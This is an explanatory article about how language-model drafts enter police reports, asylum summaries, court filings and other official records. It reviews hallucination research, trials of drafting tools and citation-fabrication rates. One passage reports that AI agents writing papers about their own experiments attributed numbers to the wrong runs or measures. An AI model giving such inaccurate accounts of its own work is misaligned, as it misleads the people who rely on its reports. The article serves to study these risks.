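# Language Model Outputs in Official and Legal Records

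## How model-written text enters official records

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that generate text in reply to written instructions. Lawyers, police officers, civil servants, consultants, auditors and some judges now use them to draft documents that courts and public bodies keep. A prosecutor may read a police report months after the incident, or a minister may cite a consultant's study, without having seen how the text was produced. Language models sometimes produce false statements that sound as confident as true ones, so it matters how far these later readers can rely on the documents.

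### What makes a record official

An official record is a document that a court, agency or auditor keeps and that others may rely on without redoing the work behind it. In the 1995 article *Reliability and Authenticity*, the archival scholar Duranti described this property as a record's capacity to stand for a fact. For example, an official who sees a valid certificate of citizenship treats the holder as a citizen without reopening the question.

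Duranti traced trust in a record to its form and the procedure that produced it. The form usually includes a date, which ties the writer to the events, and a signature, which makes a named person responsible for the content. The procedure determines who may sign, who must report what, and where the document goes next. Readers who were not present want to know that a competent person made the record in the ordinary course of work, soon after the events, and had a duty to get it right or a direct interest in doing so. Sign-off means that a named person takes responsibility for a document, even if another person or a language model drafted it.

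The Society of American Archivists warns in its dictionary entry *reliability* that a record can meet every requirement of authorship and procedure and still be inaccurate. According to an older glossary from the society, people usually infer the accuracy of administrative and legal records from their reliability, and verify it only when that reliability is very low. Sometimes this inference becomes a formal presumption. In GAO's *Jack S. Groff* (1975), the US Comptroller General presumed from a personnel record that an employee's appointment was proper, absent clear evidence of error.

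MacNeil's *Trusting Records in a Postmodern World* describes two ways officials handle records of events they did not witness. They control and supervise the people who make the records, or they check whether the record itself is complete. Under the second approach, a record counts as reliable if it looks reliable to anyone who reads it. A language model can produce nearly everything that makes a record look reliable, including the headings, the official tone and the orderly sequence of facts. A person then adds the signature, and may not have checked the text carefully, or at all, before signing.

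An authentic record is what it claims to be and has not been tampered with, but it may still be unreliable. Duranti stressed that a seal or time stamp does not make an unreliable document any more reliable.

### How a language model produces text

Developers train a model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until the probabilities it assigns to sequences of words resemble those in the training text. To answer a user, the program takes the instruction (the prompt) and any documents the user supplied, then adds one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each based on the text before it. This basic procedure does not check whether the resulting sentences are true.

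Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed mathematically that such training leads to errors even when the training text contains none. They related writing to an easier task, that of sorting plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Their test mixes equal parts of valid text and random errors, and counts a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If err_iiv is the share of statements that this test sorts wrongly, the model's own rate of error when it writes satisfies

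err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities for statements above the threshold differ from the true probabilities, and it is small after the first stage of training. The ratio |V|/|E| is small wherever wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. A birthday, for example, has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. In such cases, a model that cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones must write many invalid ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only this first stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

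The same analysis explains why fluent wording is no sign that a statement is true. A model learns spelling, grammar and the layout of a legal citation well because they follow patterns, but the page on which a particular judgment begins follows no pattern and may have appeared in the training data once or never. Later training can reduce the errors, and a model can also abstain, or decline to answer, when it lacks support for an answer. But Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", which rewards guessing.

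Readers do not reliably make up for this. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations from a model raised people's confidence in its answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In the experiment in *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), advice from an AI system generally improved participants' accuracy, but their confidence rose under every style of advice, including styles that did not improve accuracy.

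Many professional tools first search a chosen collection, such as statutes or a case file, and give the model the passages they find along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It lets the model draw on documents outside its training text and lets the tool list its sources. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, note that RAG lowers the risk of false statements but does not remove it, since the search may miss the right document or the model may misstate what the search found.

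Retrieval also changes the typical error. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) reports that legal tools without retrieval invented citations wholesale, while tools with retrieval tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete for the purpose. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined eight retrieval-based systems claim by claim and found that most faulty answers contained a single unsupported or contradicted claim among otherwise correct ones. In the best system, built on the 2025 model GPT-5, fewer than 2% of claims were faulty, but each answer made many claims, so between 8% and 20% of answers contained at least one faulty claim.

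### Fabrication, misrepresentation and omission

A hallucination is a model-written statement that is presented as fact but is false or unsupported by its sources. It can be a fabrication or a misrepresentation. An omission is a different kind of fault, because every sentence in the text may be true.

Suppose a council's housing inspector visits a block of six flats. She notes damp in two of them and erratic readings from her moisture meter. She then asks a model to turn the notes into a report.

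- **Fabrication:** the report states that the readings "exceed the limit set in the 2021 National Damp Survey". There is no such survey, so this is also a fabricated citation, a reference to a source that does not exist.
- **Misrepresentation:** the report cites the inspector's notes for the statement that "damp is present throughout the building". The notes are real, but they record damp in two flats out of six.
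- **Omission:** the report gives the readings correctly and leaves out the remark about the meter.

Searching for a fabricated source often reveals that it does not exist, but a checker has to open and read a real source to find out whether the text misrepresents it. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that even this check is demanding in law. The source must exist and support the statement, but it must also apply to the case at hand, be current on the relevant date and have the authority that the text claims for it. For example, an accurate summary of an old rule may be useless to the person asking.

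Numbers are especially prone to misrepresentation. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numerical claims in 18 research papers that AI agents, models that can run programs and experiments on their own, had written about their own work. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files but came from a different experiment, measure or run than the paper claimed. A check that only searched the files for each number would have passed 87% to 95% of these. The study used scientific papers from a benchmark, so the proportion may not carry over to government or audit work, but a model could misattribute figures from a table of costs or case counts in the same way.

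A checker needs the whole source to find an omission. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) uses transcripts of sworn pre-trial testimony that average about 3,760 lines each. Without software support, someone correcting a summary has to compare it with the full transcript, which uses up much of the time the summary saved. The paper's prototype extracts a list of facts from the transcript and shows which ones the summary lacks. A model also writes that list, so the checker would still miss a fact absent from both the list and the summary.

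### The routes into the record

The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memorandum of August 2026, lists five common uses of AI in federal agencies: answering research questions, summarising documents, writing first drafts, producing transcripts or summaries of meetings, and revising existing text. A model's reply is probably a record if an employee saves it in an agency system and uses it for official business, but probably not if the employee just reads it and forgets it.

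Across courts, agencies and audit work, the output takes five main routes.

| Route | What a model may draft | Who signs | Who relies on it next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party's filing | Argument, statement of facts, citations | A lawyer, or a self-represented litigant (a party without a lawyer) | The judge and the opposing party |
| An official's report or case summary | Account of an incident, interview or inspection | A police officer, inspector or caseworker | Prosecutors, decision-makers, later caseworkers |
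| A consultant's or auditor's report | Literature review, analysis, working papers | The firm or the responsible auditor | The client agency, legislators, investors |
| An expert's evidence | Calculations, summaries of research, parts of the opinion | The expert | The court |
| A judge's decision | Summary of the arguments, draft reasoning | The judge | The parties, appeal courts, later courts |

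Errors in model-written text are more likely to be discovered in some kinds of record than in others. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up the cases cited in a filing, and [fabricated citations] have repeatedly come to light there. Nobody has as strong a reason to check a routine case summary against the interview it is based on.

Text that enters the record by one route can also influence what enters by another. Calder and colleagues traced this in the criminal justice system of England and Wales, where police material informs charging decisions, defence lawyers' advice and the evidence at trial. An invented detail in a witness statement can make a weak case look strong enough to prosecute, or cause a sound case to fail if the defence finds the detail and uses it to discredit the witness.

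### Known and hidden origin

Sometimes the reader knows that a model wrote the text because the document includes a note to that effect or the agency kept a log. Archivists have begun to call such information paradata, which Franks defines as covering the procedures and tools used to produce a document and the people who carried out those procedures. If nobody recorded this information, or if it was left behind in another system, the reader cannot determine with certainty from the wording alone whether a model wrote the text.

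Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, set out the reason in terms of probability. Suppose that every text comes either from a human or from a model, that both are equally likely beforehand, and that a perfect detector knows exactly how probable each text is under either source. Its best strategy is to pick the likelier source, and its average error is then

½ · [1 − TV]

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 when no text could have come from both sources and 0 when the two produce texts with identical probabilities. Wherever the two overlap, some error is unavoidable. Stock phrases might be expected to increase the overlap, which would make official prose a hard case, but Schnell notes that this is an empirical question.

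Even a good detector can mislead when model-written texts are rare. In Schnell's example, a detector catches 95% of model-written texts and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If 1% of 10,000 texts come from a model, it flags about 590, and only 95 of those (16%) are model-written. If half the texts come from a model, 95% of its flags are right. Detectors tuned to one narrow kind of document have done very well on that kind. But a flag on a single report is weak evidence if the reader doesn't know how common model drafting is in that office.

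### One sentence followed through the file

The housing inspector's notes also include the line "Tenant in flat 4 thinks leak started after roof work in March," which the model's draft changes to "The leak in flat 4 began after the roof work in March." The draft no longer shows that this is the tenant's view, or that she is unsure of it. The inspector can easily correct this now, because the notes, the prompt and the draft are all on screen. But nothing in the draft marks which parts came from the notes and which the model supplied.

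The inspector reads the draft, corrects the address, pastes the text into the council's template and signs. Her signature covers every sentence equally, so a colleague who opens the report cannot tell which sentences she wrote, which she checked against her notes and which she only read.

The council then files the report as a PDF under the case number, with the inspector as author. Her notes stay in a notebook, and the prompt and draft stay in her account with the software supplier until someone deletes them. The file records a name and a date, but not the tool, the prompt or the source of the statement.

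Five months later, another official decides the tenant's claim for compensation and writes, "The council's inspection established that the roof work in March caused the leak," citing the report. "Began after" has become "caused", a mistake people also make without help from a model, and one tenant's belief has become the finding of a public body. A reader who follows the citation finds a signed report that gives no reason to check where the claim came from.

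The repetition also makes the claim look better supported. InterPARES, a research project on electronic records, lists increasing the number of authors who report among the ways to make a record trustworthy. That works when the authors know the facts independently. In the housing case, two official documents seem to agree, but the second merely repeats the first, and a retrieval tool that searches the case file may return both. Only the inspector's notebook still contains the word "thinks". The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar problem with an invented judgment that a court quoted as a warning. Two legal databases at first loaded the judgment's text and added links.

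## Records drafted from interviews and recordings

The housing inspector worked from her own notes, and her notebook was the only record of the tenant's doubt. Police forces and immigration authorities now use tools that start from a recording or a full transcript of what people said. That source usually survives, so a later reader could compare the finished text with it. However, this comparison takes up some of the time that agencies mainly buy these tools to save.

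### From body-camera audio to a signed report

The most closely studied police tool is Draft One, made by Axon, an American company that also sells body cameras and Tasers. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), by Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, most of them Axon employees, describes how the company's system works.

After an incident, the officer uploads the body-camera footage and enters a few details, such as the type of incident and the seriousness of the charge. Speech-recognition software transcribes the audio, and a language model writes a draft from the transcript, following Axon's standing instructions on quality and safety. Where a report needs something that the transcript lacks, the model leaves a gap marked INSERT for the officer to fill in. The officer cannot continue until every gap has been edited. The officer then signs with their full name and submits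 the report, and a supervisor, usually a sergeant or above, approves it or sends it back. The digital-rights group EFF notes that the model's draft disappears when the officer closes the window.

Published accounts differ on whether the model uses the details the officer enters when it drafts the report. Kulkarni and colleagues write that the draft reflects only the transcript. *No Man's Hand* (2024), by Adams, Barter and colleagues, who tested the product in a police department, describes a draft based on both the transcript and the officer's entries. The difference matters because an entry that mentions an assault could lead the model to describe an ambiguous exchange as one.

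Adams and colleagues list two more safeguards that Axon advertises. The software can plant errors for the officer to find, and a department can set a minimum amount of text that the officer must write. Both features make the officer work on the draft, but neither requires anyone to compare its other sentences with the recording, so a false sentence with no gap to fill can go unnoticed.

### What the transcript gets wrong and what it lacks

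Body cameras record traffic, radio chatter and people talking over one another. Kulkarni and colleagues warn that the software can misattribute some of a speaker's words in such recordings. A police report could then say that the suspect made a threat that actually came from a bystander.

Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested four recent systems on 27 publicly released recordings from British police cameras, 118 minutes in all. None of the four was Draft One, and all of them analysed video as well as sound. The systems got between 5.7% and 13.7% of the words wrong. They were much worse at identifying whether the speaker was an officer, a member of the public or someone else, getting this right for only 52% to 72% of utterances.

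The same systems also listed events, such as a search or the use of handcuffs, and the footage did not support between 14% and 30% of the events they listed. Most of the recordings came from news outlets and showed serious incidents, so error rates in routine encounters may be lower. Every system performed worse on noisy recordings. According to the ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation that opposes these tools, Axon customers have reported that Draft One also performed worse in loud places and with long interviews, pursuits and traffic accidents.

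Even a perfect transcript of what people said leaves out a clenched fist, a smell of alcohol or a man backing away with his hands raised. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief interviewed in RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), said that such non-verbal communication is often more valuable than the words, especially when someone is lying.

Departments can partly make up for this by having officers talk more. In the trial by Adams and colleagues, trainers taught officers to describe their actions and observations aloud and to record a spoken summary. This gets more of the scene into the transcript, but it also adds the officer's interpretation to the source material. If an officer calls out "he's reaching for something", a model with only the audio cannot verify this.

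Adding video would help with some of these omissions. But as Mustafa and Husain point out, the footage shows the scene only from the officer's position. A description can therefore match the recording and still be wrong about what happened.

### What officers write without a model

Reports written entirely by people have these faults too. *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* (Milne, Nunan and colleagues, 2022) compared 15 recorded interviews of witnesses and victims in the United Kingdom to the statements that the interviewing officers wrote by hand. The witnesses had signed these statements as accurate.

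All 15 statements contained errors. One witness spoke of a "few of the lads", which the officer changed to "gang of youths". Another said, "I didn't actually see any damage," which the officer left out. Thirteen statements included details the witness had never mentioned, such as "There were no obstructions to my view." In the worst case, omissions made up 52% of the details the researchers counted. The sample was small and most cases were thefts, so the percentages are a rough guide at best. But officers working alone invented, misrepresented and omitted information, much as language models do.

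The best argument for drafting from a recording is that a model with a transcript has every recorded word available when it writes, including remarks that don't fit the rest of the account. The officer in Milne's study had to listen, ask questions, remember the answers and write, all at about the same time. The model may still leave out a remark, but a defence lawyer with access to the recording can find it.

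Much of that benefit comes from the recording, though, and a department can record interviews without using a language model. Milne and colleagues recommended recording all such interviews on video.

Axon also offers evidence that its drafts improve the finished report. Kulkarni and colleagues had 24 experts compare 113 pairs of reports, one written with the system and one without, and did not tell them which was which. On a five-point scale, the assisted reports scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97, p = 0.033) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75, p = 0.019), and about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity. Accuracy was not among the five qualities rated. Neither difference would be statistically significant under a common correction for testing five qualities at once, which divides the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 by five, lowering it to 0.01.

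### The Manchester trial

In Axon's publicity for Draft One, an officer whose agency was trying the product reported 82% less time spent on reports. Kulkarni and colleagues, also relying on users' accounts, give a smaller reduction of about 22 minutes per report, or 42%. The Federation of American Scientists, in *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, notes that about three quarters of US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers and therefore very few IT staff. Most departments therefore lack the staff to test such claims themselves.

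In the spring of 2024, Adams and colleagues worked with the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, to test whether Draft One reduced the time officers spent on reports. The researchers randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual. They published their hypothesis and method in advance. The only outcome they measured was the time from opening a report in the records system to submitting it, for 755 reports.

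The researchers found no significant time saving. In the main analysis, assisted reports were about 30 minutes faster, but the standard error was 40 minutes, so the true effect could plausibly lie between 107 minutes saved and 48 minutes lost. The range is wide because a few reports took extremely long. The researchers had planned the size of the trial around a standard deviation of 47 minutes, but the actual figure was over 500.

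Taken alone, then, the main analysis says little. The supplementary ones are much more informative:

| Analysis | Estimated effect of Draft One | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| All reports, in minutes | 30 minutes faster | 107 faster to 48 slower |
| All reports, on a logarithmic scale | 2% faster | 20% faster to 20% slower |
| Without the longest 5% of reports | 3 minutes slower | 4 faster to 10 slower |
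| Only reports under one hour | Under 1 minute slower | 3 faster to 4 slower |

The ranges follow from the estimates and standard errors that Adams and colleagues published. The logarithmic analysis limits the influence of the extreme reports without excluding them. It rules out a saving of 82%, or even 42%, in the total time per report, but not a saving of 10%. A further comparison of 6,084 reports from a full year also found no significant effect.

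Adams and colleagues suggest two explanations. Many officers already used templates for common offences, so they had less typing to save. The narrative is also only part of a report, since officers must enter data on every person they spoke to and every item they seized. Draft One may therefore reduce the time spent writing but make little difference to the time the whole report takes. The trial covered one department and a version of the product that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, so a newer model or a different records system might produce different results.

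Officers' impressions are a poor substitute for such measurements. Adams told RTI International that about half of the officers who had used the tool believed it had saved them time, so a department that only surveyed its staff would have concluded that the product worked. Some of those officers may have been right, because an average effect near zero can include gains for some people and losses for others.

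Results elsewhere are mixed. In comments that the ACLU published, Adams cites a study by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird in which a different tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. He also cites one by Rotenstein and colleagues in which software that drafts doctors' notes saved about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments. Drafting from recordings can save time, but the savings measured so far are much smaller than those in Axon's publicity.

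### What supervisors notice

A tool that saves no time might still be worth buying if it produced better reports. Adams et al. tested report quality in a later experiment with 92 supervisors, who averaged almost 22 years' experience approving police reports. The supervisors made 354 ratings of 80 reports from a randomised trial without knowing which ones involved AI. According to the ACLU, officers had drafted 20 of the 80 with Draft One.

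The supervisors' overall ratings did not differ between the two kinds of report, but their accuracy ratings were lower for the AI-assisted reports (p = 0.038). Adams described this effect as a drop from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. The ratings reflect the supervisors' perception of accuracy, not a check of each report against the footage. A computer analysis of the wording found the AI-assisted reports more complex and harder to read.

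The accuracy result is weaker than it looks. Adams et al. compared the reports on six dimensions, and the more comparisons a researcher makes, the likelier it is that one of them will look significant by luck. If the tool had no effect at all and the six comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.038 would be

1 − (1 − 0.038)⁶ ≈ 0.21

or about one in five. The simple correction for six comparisons would require a p-value below 0.008. The objection would lose most of its force if the team had singled out accuracy before seeing the data.

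Adams et al. also cite as evidence the fact that the AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six dimensions. They apply a sign test, which treats each dimension as a coin toss, and six tosses all land the same way with probability 2 × (½)⁶ = 0.031. The test assumes that the dimensions are independent, but the same supervisors rated the same reports on all of them. A supervisor who dislikes a report is likely to mark it down for clarity, completeness and usefulness together. If each pair of dimensions had a correlation of one half, all six differences would point the same way by chance about 29% of the time (2/7, for normally distributed estimates). The result also depends on the number of dimensions. The ACLU's account lists only five scales, for which the same test gives 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

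So the experiment gives some reason to suspect that the reports were less accurate, but does not prove it. It is stronger evidence against the vendors' claim of higher quality, since none of the six differences favoured the tool.

Supervisors did no better than chance at identifying which reports involved AI. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, which is to be expected of drafts that contain only what the microphone picked up, but they approved about 22% of the reports in each group. That figure matches earlier estimates of how many reports pass at the first attempt. If the ratings were spread evenly, only about 90 of them concerned AI-assisted reports, so the experiment could have missed a difference in approval of up to ten percentage points. Even so, a department would be unwise to rely on supervisors to notice what is missing from the transcript.

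### How a draft changes what people remember

An error in a draft can also affect the memory of a reader who may later testify or decide the case. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, tested this with 432 participants. Everyone first read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated report of it, which was accurate for some and contained misinformation for others. They then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident.

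Participants who had read the misinformation remembered the incident significantly less well, and their view of it also changed. The effect was especially large among people who identified strongly with the police.

Spearing and colleagues tried two safeguards. In one, participants actively looked for errors in the report, and in the other they watched the body-camera footage, a task the software is supposed to spare people. The journal article describes these safeguards as "largely effective", while the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), reports "partial protection". Both descriptions fit safeguards that reduce the harm without removing it.

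None of the participants had been present at the incident, so they were more like prosecutors or supervisors than the officer at the scene. An officer can check the draft against memory, though that memory may also be unreliable. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) showed 28 people a 36-second video of a robbery and had them write witness statements with help from GPT. Half the conditions used the ordinary chatbot, and half used a version with instructions based on a standard protocol for interviewing witnesses. People who used the ordinary version judged the intruder more harshly afterwards. With the guided version, how clearly people thought they remembered the event more closely matched how much they actually recalled. The study was small and had no group that wrote unaided, so it cannot show whether using a chatbot is worse than writing without one, but it suggests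 that how the chatbot asks questions matters.

Several people who work with police reports worry that officers who do not write their own reports will not remember the incidents. Adams, a former police officer who has taught report writing, told RTI International that officers are very likely to recall less as they move from writing reports to reviewing them. Quinn said the worst outcome would be an officer who, when cross-examined a year after a homicide, can only say that the AI wrote the report and that they signed it.

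Adams's remedy is for the officer to start with an outline, rough notes or a spoken account, have the model put this into good English, and then edit every sentence. This would probably preserve more of the officer's own memory in the record. It would also give up much of the promised time saving, though that saving may be small, judging by the Manchester results.

### Ferguson's argument about suspicion

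The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson makes the fullest legal case for caution in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025). Ferguson starts from the fact that a police report is often the only official account of an incident. Prosecutors use it to decide on charges, and judges use it to decide whether to hold someone before trial. It also affects plea bargains and sentences. Minor cases often get little further investigation, so the report may be most of what the court has.

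Under American law, an officer needs "reasonable suspicion" to stop someone and "probable cause" to make an arrest, and the officer's report sets out the facts behind each. Ferguson worries that a language model can fill gaps in those facts, or in the legal reasoning, with what usually appears in such reports. Suppose an officer stopped a man on a hunch. If the draft supplies a plausible reason that the officer did not have at the time, and the officer accepts it, the court will assess a suspicion that nobody held. Ferguson calls this "generative suspicion".

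How much people worry about police reports drafted by language models depends partly on what they think the reports are for. Ferguson contrasts a narrow view, in which a report is a working tool of the justice system, with a broader one, in which writing it also holds officers to account. A clear and accurate draft is an improvement on the narrow view, whoever composed it. But on the broader view, even a fully accurate draft has a drawback, because officers no longer have to explain in their own words why they used their powers.

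Part of this criticism also applies to reports that officers write themselves. Officers already use templates and stock phrases, and Milne's officers added convenient details without any software. A recording makes such additions easier to expose, but only if a lawyer has time to go through the footage, which is least likely in the minor cases where Ferguson thinks the report matters most.

### The Home Office's summaries of asylum interviews

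People who seek asylum in the United Kingdom explain in an interview why they fear returning home. An official of the Home Office, the interior ministry, then decides the claim. The interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and the ministry's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense it. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Unlike a police officer checking a draft, the reader of such a summary may have no memory of the events or the interview to check it against.

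The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on a pilot of an AI tool in two decision-making units. In the first eight-week phase, 60 officials used the tool and 15 did not. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. Officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Officials with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, and a check on a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups.

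This result is more encouraging than Manchester's, and it is plausible because language models summarise long texts well. Users said that the summary refreshed their memory of a case and showed them what the claim was about. In the survey after the first phase, 77% said it helped them understand the case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using it. But officials logged their own times, and the Manchester officers' experience shows that such impressions can differ widely from measured times. The ministry also chose the two units because they were available, and acknowledges that they may not be typical.

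The survey found that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, a figure both sides of the later dispute have repeated. Only 26 people answered, so 23% is about six people. The second phase received only six replies, which the Home Office left out.

Some users also complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple. An official who doubts a sentence therefore has to search the transcript for its source, and some interviewees said this meant the summaries saved little time.

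### The summaries that officials never saw

Technical specialists checked every summary before the pilot's officials received it. They removed the 9% they found to be inaccurate or missing information, and those cases went ahead as usual, without a summary.

Removing faulty summaries was a sensible way to protect the people whose claims were at stake, but it limits what the pilot can show. Out of every 1,000 summaries, the specialists would have removed about 90, and officials would have worked with the other 910. The finding that decision quality did not suffer applies only to those 910. The pilot did not test what an official does with a summary that omits, for example, the claimant's account of being tortured. The official might notice the omission when reading the transcript, or might read the transcript less carefully because the summary seemed complete.

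The 23-minute saving has the same problem, because it leaves out the time specialists spent checking the summaries. A service that kept the check would save less time overall, and one that dropped it would pass faulty summaries on to officials. Removing the faulty summaries may also have made the two groups of cases less alike. If long or confused interviews were more likely to produce faulty summaries, the group with the tool lost some of its slowest cases and the comparison group did not.

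Nor is 9% necessarily the full error rate, since it counts only the errors that the specialists found, and omissions are easy to miss.

### Live use and the dispute over it

The tool went into operation on 27 April 2026. Earlier that month, a member of parliament had asked about the error rates of the AI tools used in asylum casework. The Home Office minister Alex Norris (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*) replied on 20 April with the pilot's figures of 9% and 23%. On 28 April, he answered a second question, about how the ministry would keep faulty summaries from reaching officials, by pointing to the regular quality checks on interviews and decisions. He added that the ministry was still setting out how it would evaluate the summarisation tool and collect feedback on it.

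Open Rights Group, drawing on ministers' answers and freedom-of-information requests, found that the ministry's experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that the error rate in those samples was higher than in the pilot. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of the 203 summaries checked failed, or 22%. If the ministry drew those 203 at random, the true rate is probably between about 16% and 28%. The checkers may have applied a stricter standard than the pilot's specialists did, so the tool may not have become more than twice as bad. But these figures don't support continuing to quote the pilot's 9% as the error rate. In live use, no specialist removes the failed summaries before an official reads them.

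Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, published a legal opinion it had commissioned in March 2026. A commissioned opinion sets out one side's case and does not bind a court. The opinion concludes that the Home Office's use of the tools is likely to be unlawful, partly because the ministry did not follow the government's own AI Playbook, a guide for departments. It also raises data-protection law, since claimants who never see a summary cannot correct errors in it, and public bodies' duty to consider how their policies affect equality. The Home Office's evaluation states that the ministry has completed equality assessments for both its asylum tools and that these show compliance. *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a June 2026 briefing from Open Rights Group, objects that the ministry has not published them.

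Ministers' main answer is that people decide the claims. Norris told parliament that the tool cannot decide a claim and that officials must read all the evidence and case notes before they do. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that a Home Office spokesperson repeated the point to WIRED in October 2026 and said that the department regularly monitors the tools' performance.

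A bad summary should do limited damage if every official reads the whole transcript carefully, but that would make the 32% saving in review time hard to explain. Part of the saving may be harmless, because an official who already knows what a claim is about can read faster, and one who returns to a case after some weeks can use the summary as a reminder. The rest presumably comes from reading less, and officials then rely on the summary for the passages they skip. Open Rights Group adds that the ministry does not require caseworkers to verify the summary against the transcript. The pilot's interviewees said that the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but the memory experiments suggest that people are not good judges of this.

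Checking would be quicker if each point in the summary had a reference to the transcript. Showing the summary to the claimant, who knows best what it leaves out, would also make checking quicker. Claimants can already correct the record of their interview, as Illingworth notes, but the Home Office does not tell them that a summary exists.

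## Checking the citations in a draft filing

A line in a court filing is easier to start checking than one in an asylum summary, because the filing usually names its source. An official checking the summary has to search a long transcript. A legal citation identifies the court decision that supports a statement and the page to read. Courts publish many of their decisions, so the lawyer who signs the filing, the opposing lawyer and the judge's staff can all look them up. Researchers can too, and have measured how often models get citations wrong and how well other models catch the errors.

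### What a citation contains and how it can be wrong

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) explains the American citation format with the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The case name comes first. Next is the reporter citation, which shows that the decision begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter, second series. The pincite, 767, is the page that supports the point. The parentheses give the court and the year. Some decisions appear only in a commercial database, so their citations use a database number, such as 2019 WL 1396975 for Westlaw, instead of a reporter citation.

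From real court filings, Liu and colleagues derived five types of error:

- **Non-existent case:** a self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no decision. A checker searches a case database for the name and the reporter citation.
- **Mismatched name:** a lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* under a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. A checker looks up the number and compares the names.
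- **Wrong page:** a brief from before ChatGPT cited page 67 of a Supreme Court decision, *Benson*, when the right page was 68. A checker needs a copy that shows the original page numbers.
- **Misquotation:** a plaintiff in Colorado attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* a sentence about courts' power "to police themselves", but the quoted sentence does not appear in the decision. A checker searches the text for the exact words.
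- **Misstated holding:** a holding is what a court decided on a point of law. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving the exact content of a defamatory statement, which the decision does not discuss. A checker has to read the decision.

LexisNexis, which runs the other large American legal database, is adopting similar categories. Its warnings on decisions that discuss suspect citations will distinguish fictional citations, names, quotations and holdings, according to the UNC Law Library.

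A citation can be free of all five errors and still mislead. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model could answer yes and accurately cite a real rule that sets a 30-day limit. But the rule's next paragraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A litigant who relied on the answer might give up on day 40, with 20 days left to appeal.

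### How often models invent citations

Liu and colleagues gave eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, the same 92 requests for legal documents. Each model had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The researchers wrote the requests by working backwards from real filings that contained invented citations. The models produced over 8,000 citations, which the researchers checked in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database.

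About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were fabricated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001). The newer models also included more citations in each document and cited less famous cases. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times elsewhere, but the median for one GPT-4o model was 105. Lawyers are less likely to recognise these cases, so they have more to look up.

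These rates cover only non-existent cases and mismatched names. They exclude real cases cited with the wrong page, an invented quotation or a misstated holding, so the share of citations with any error must be higher. But the researchers modelled their requests on filings that had already gone wrong, and an ordinary request may produce fewer invented citations.

The requests were also tidier than many that models receive, since they named the document and set out the facts in numbered points. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that self-represented litigants often bury important facts, leave some out or start from a mistaken idea of the law. When they altered a sample of law-exam questions to imitate these problems, three models performed worse. Models may therefore fabricate more often for self-represented litigants than they did in response to the tidier requests,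 though Lou and Shin did not measure fabrication.

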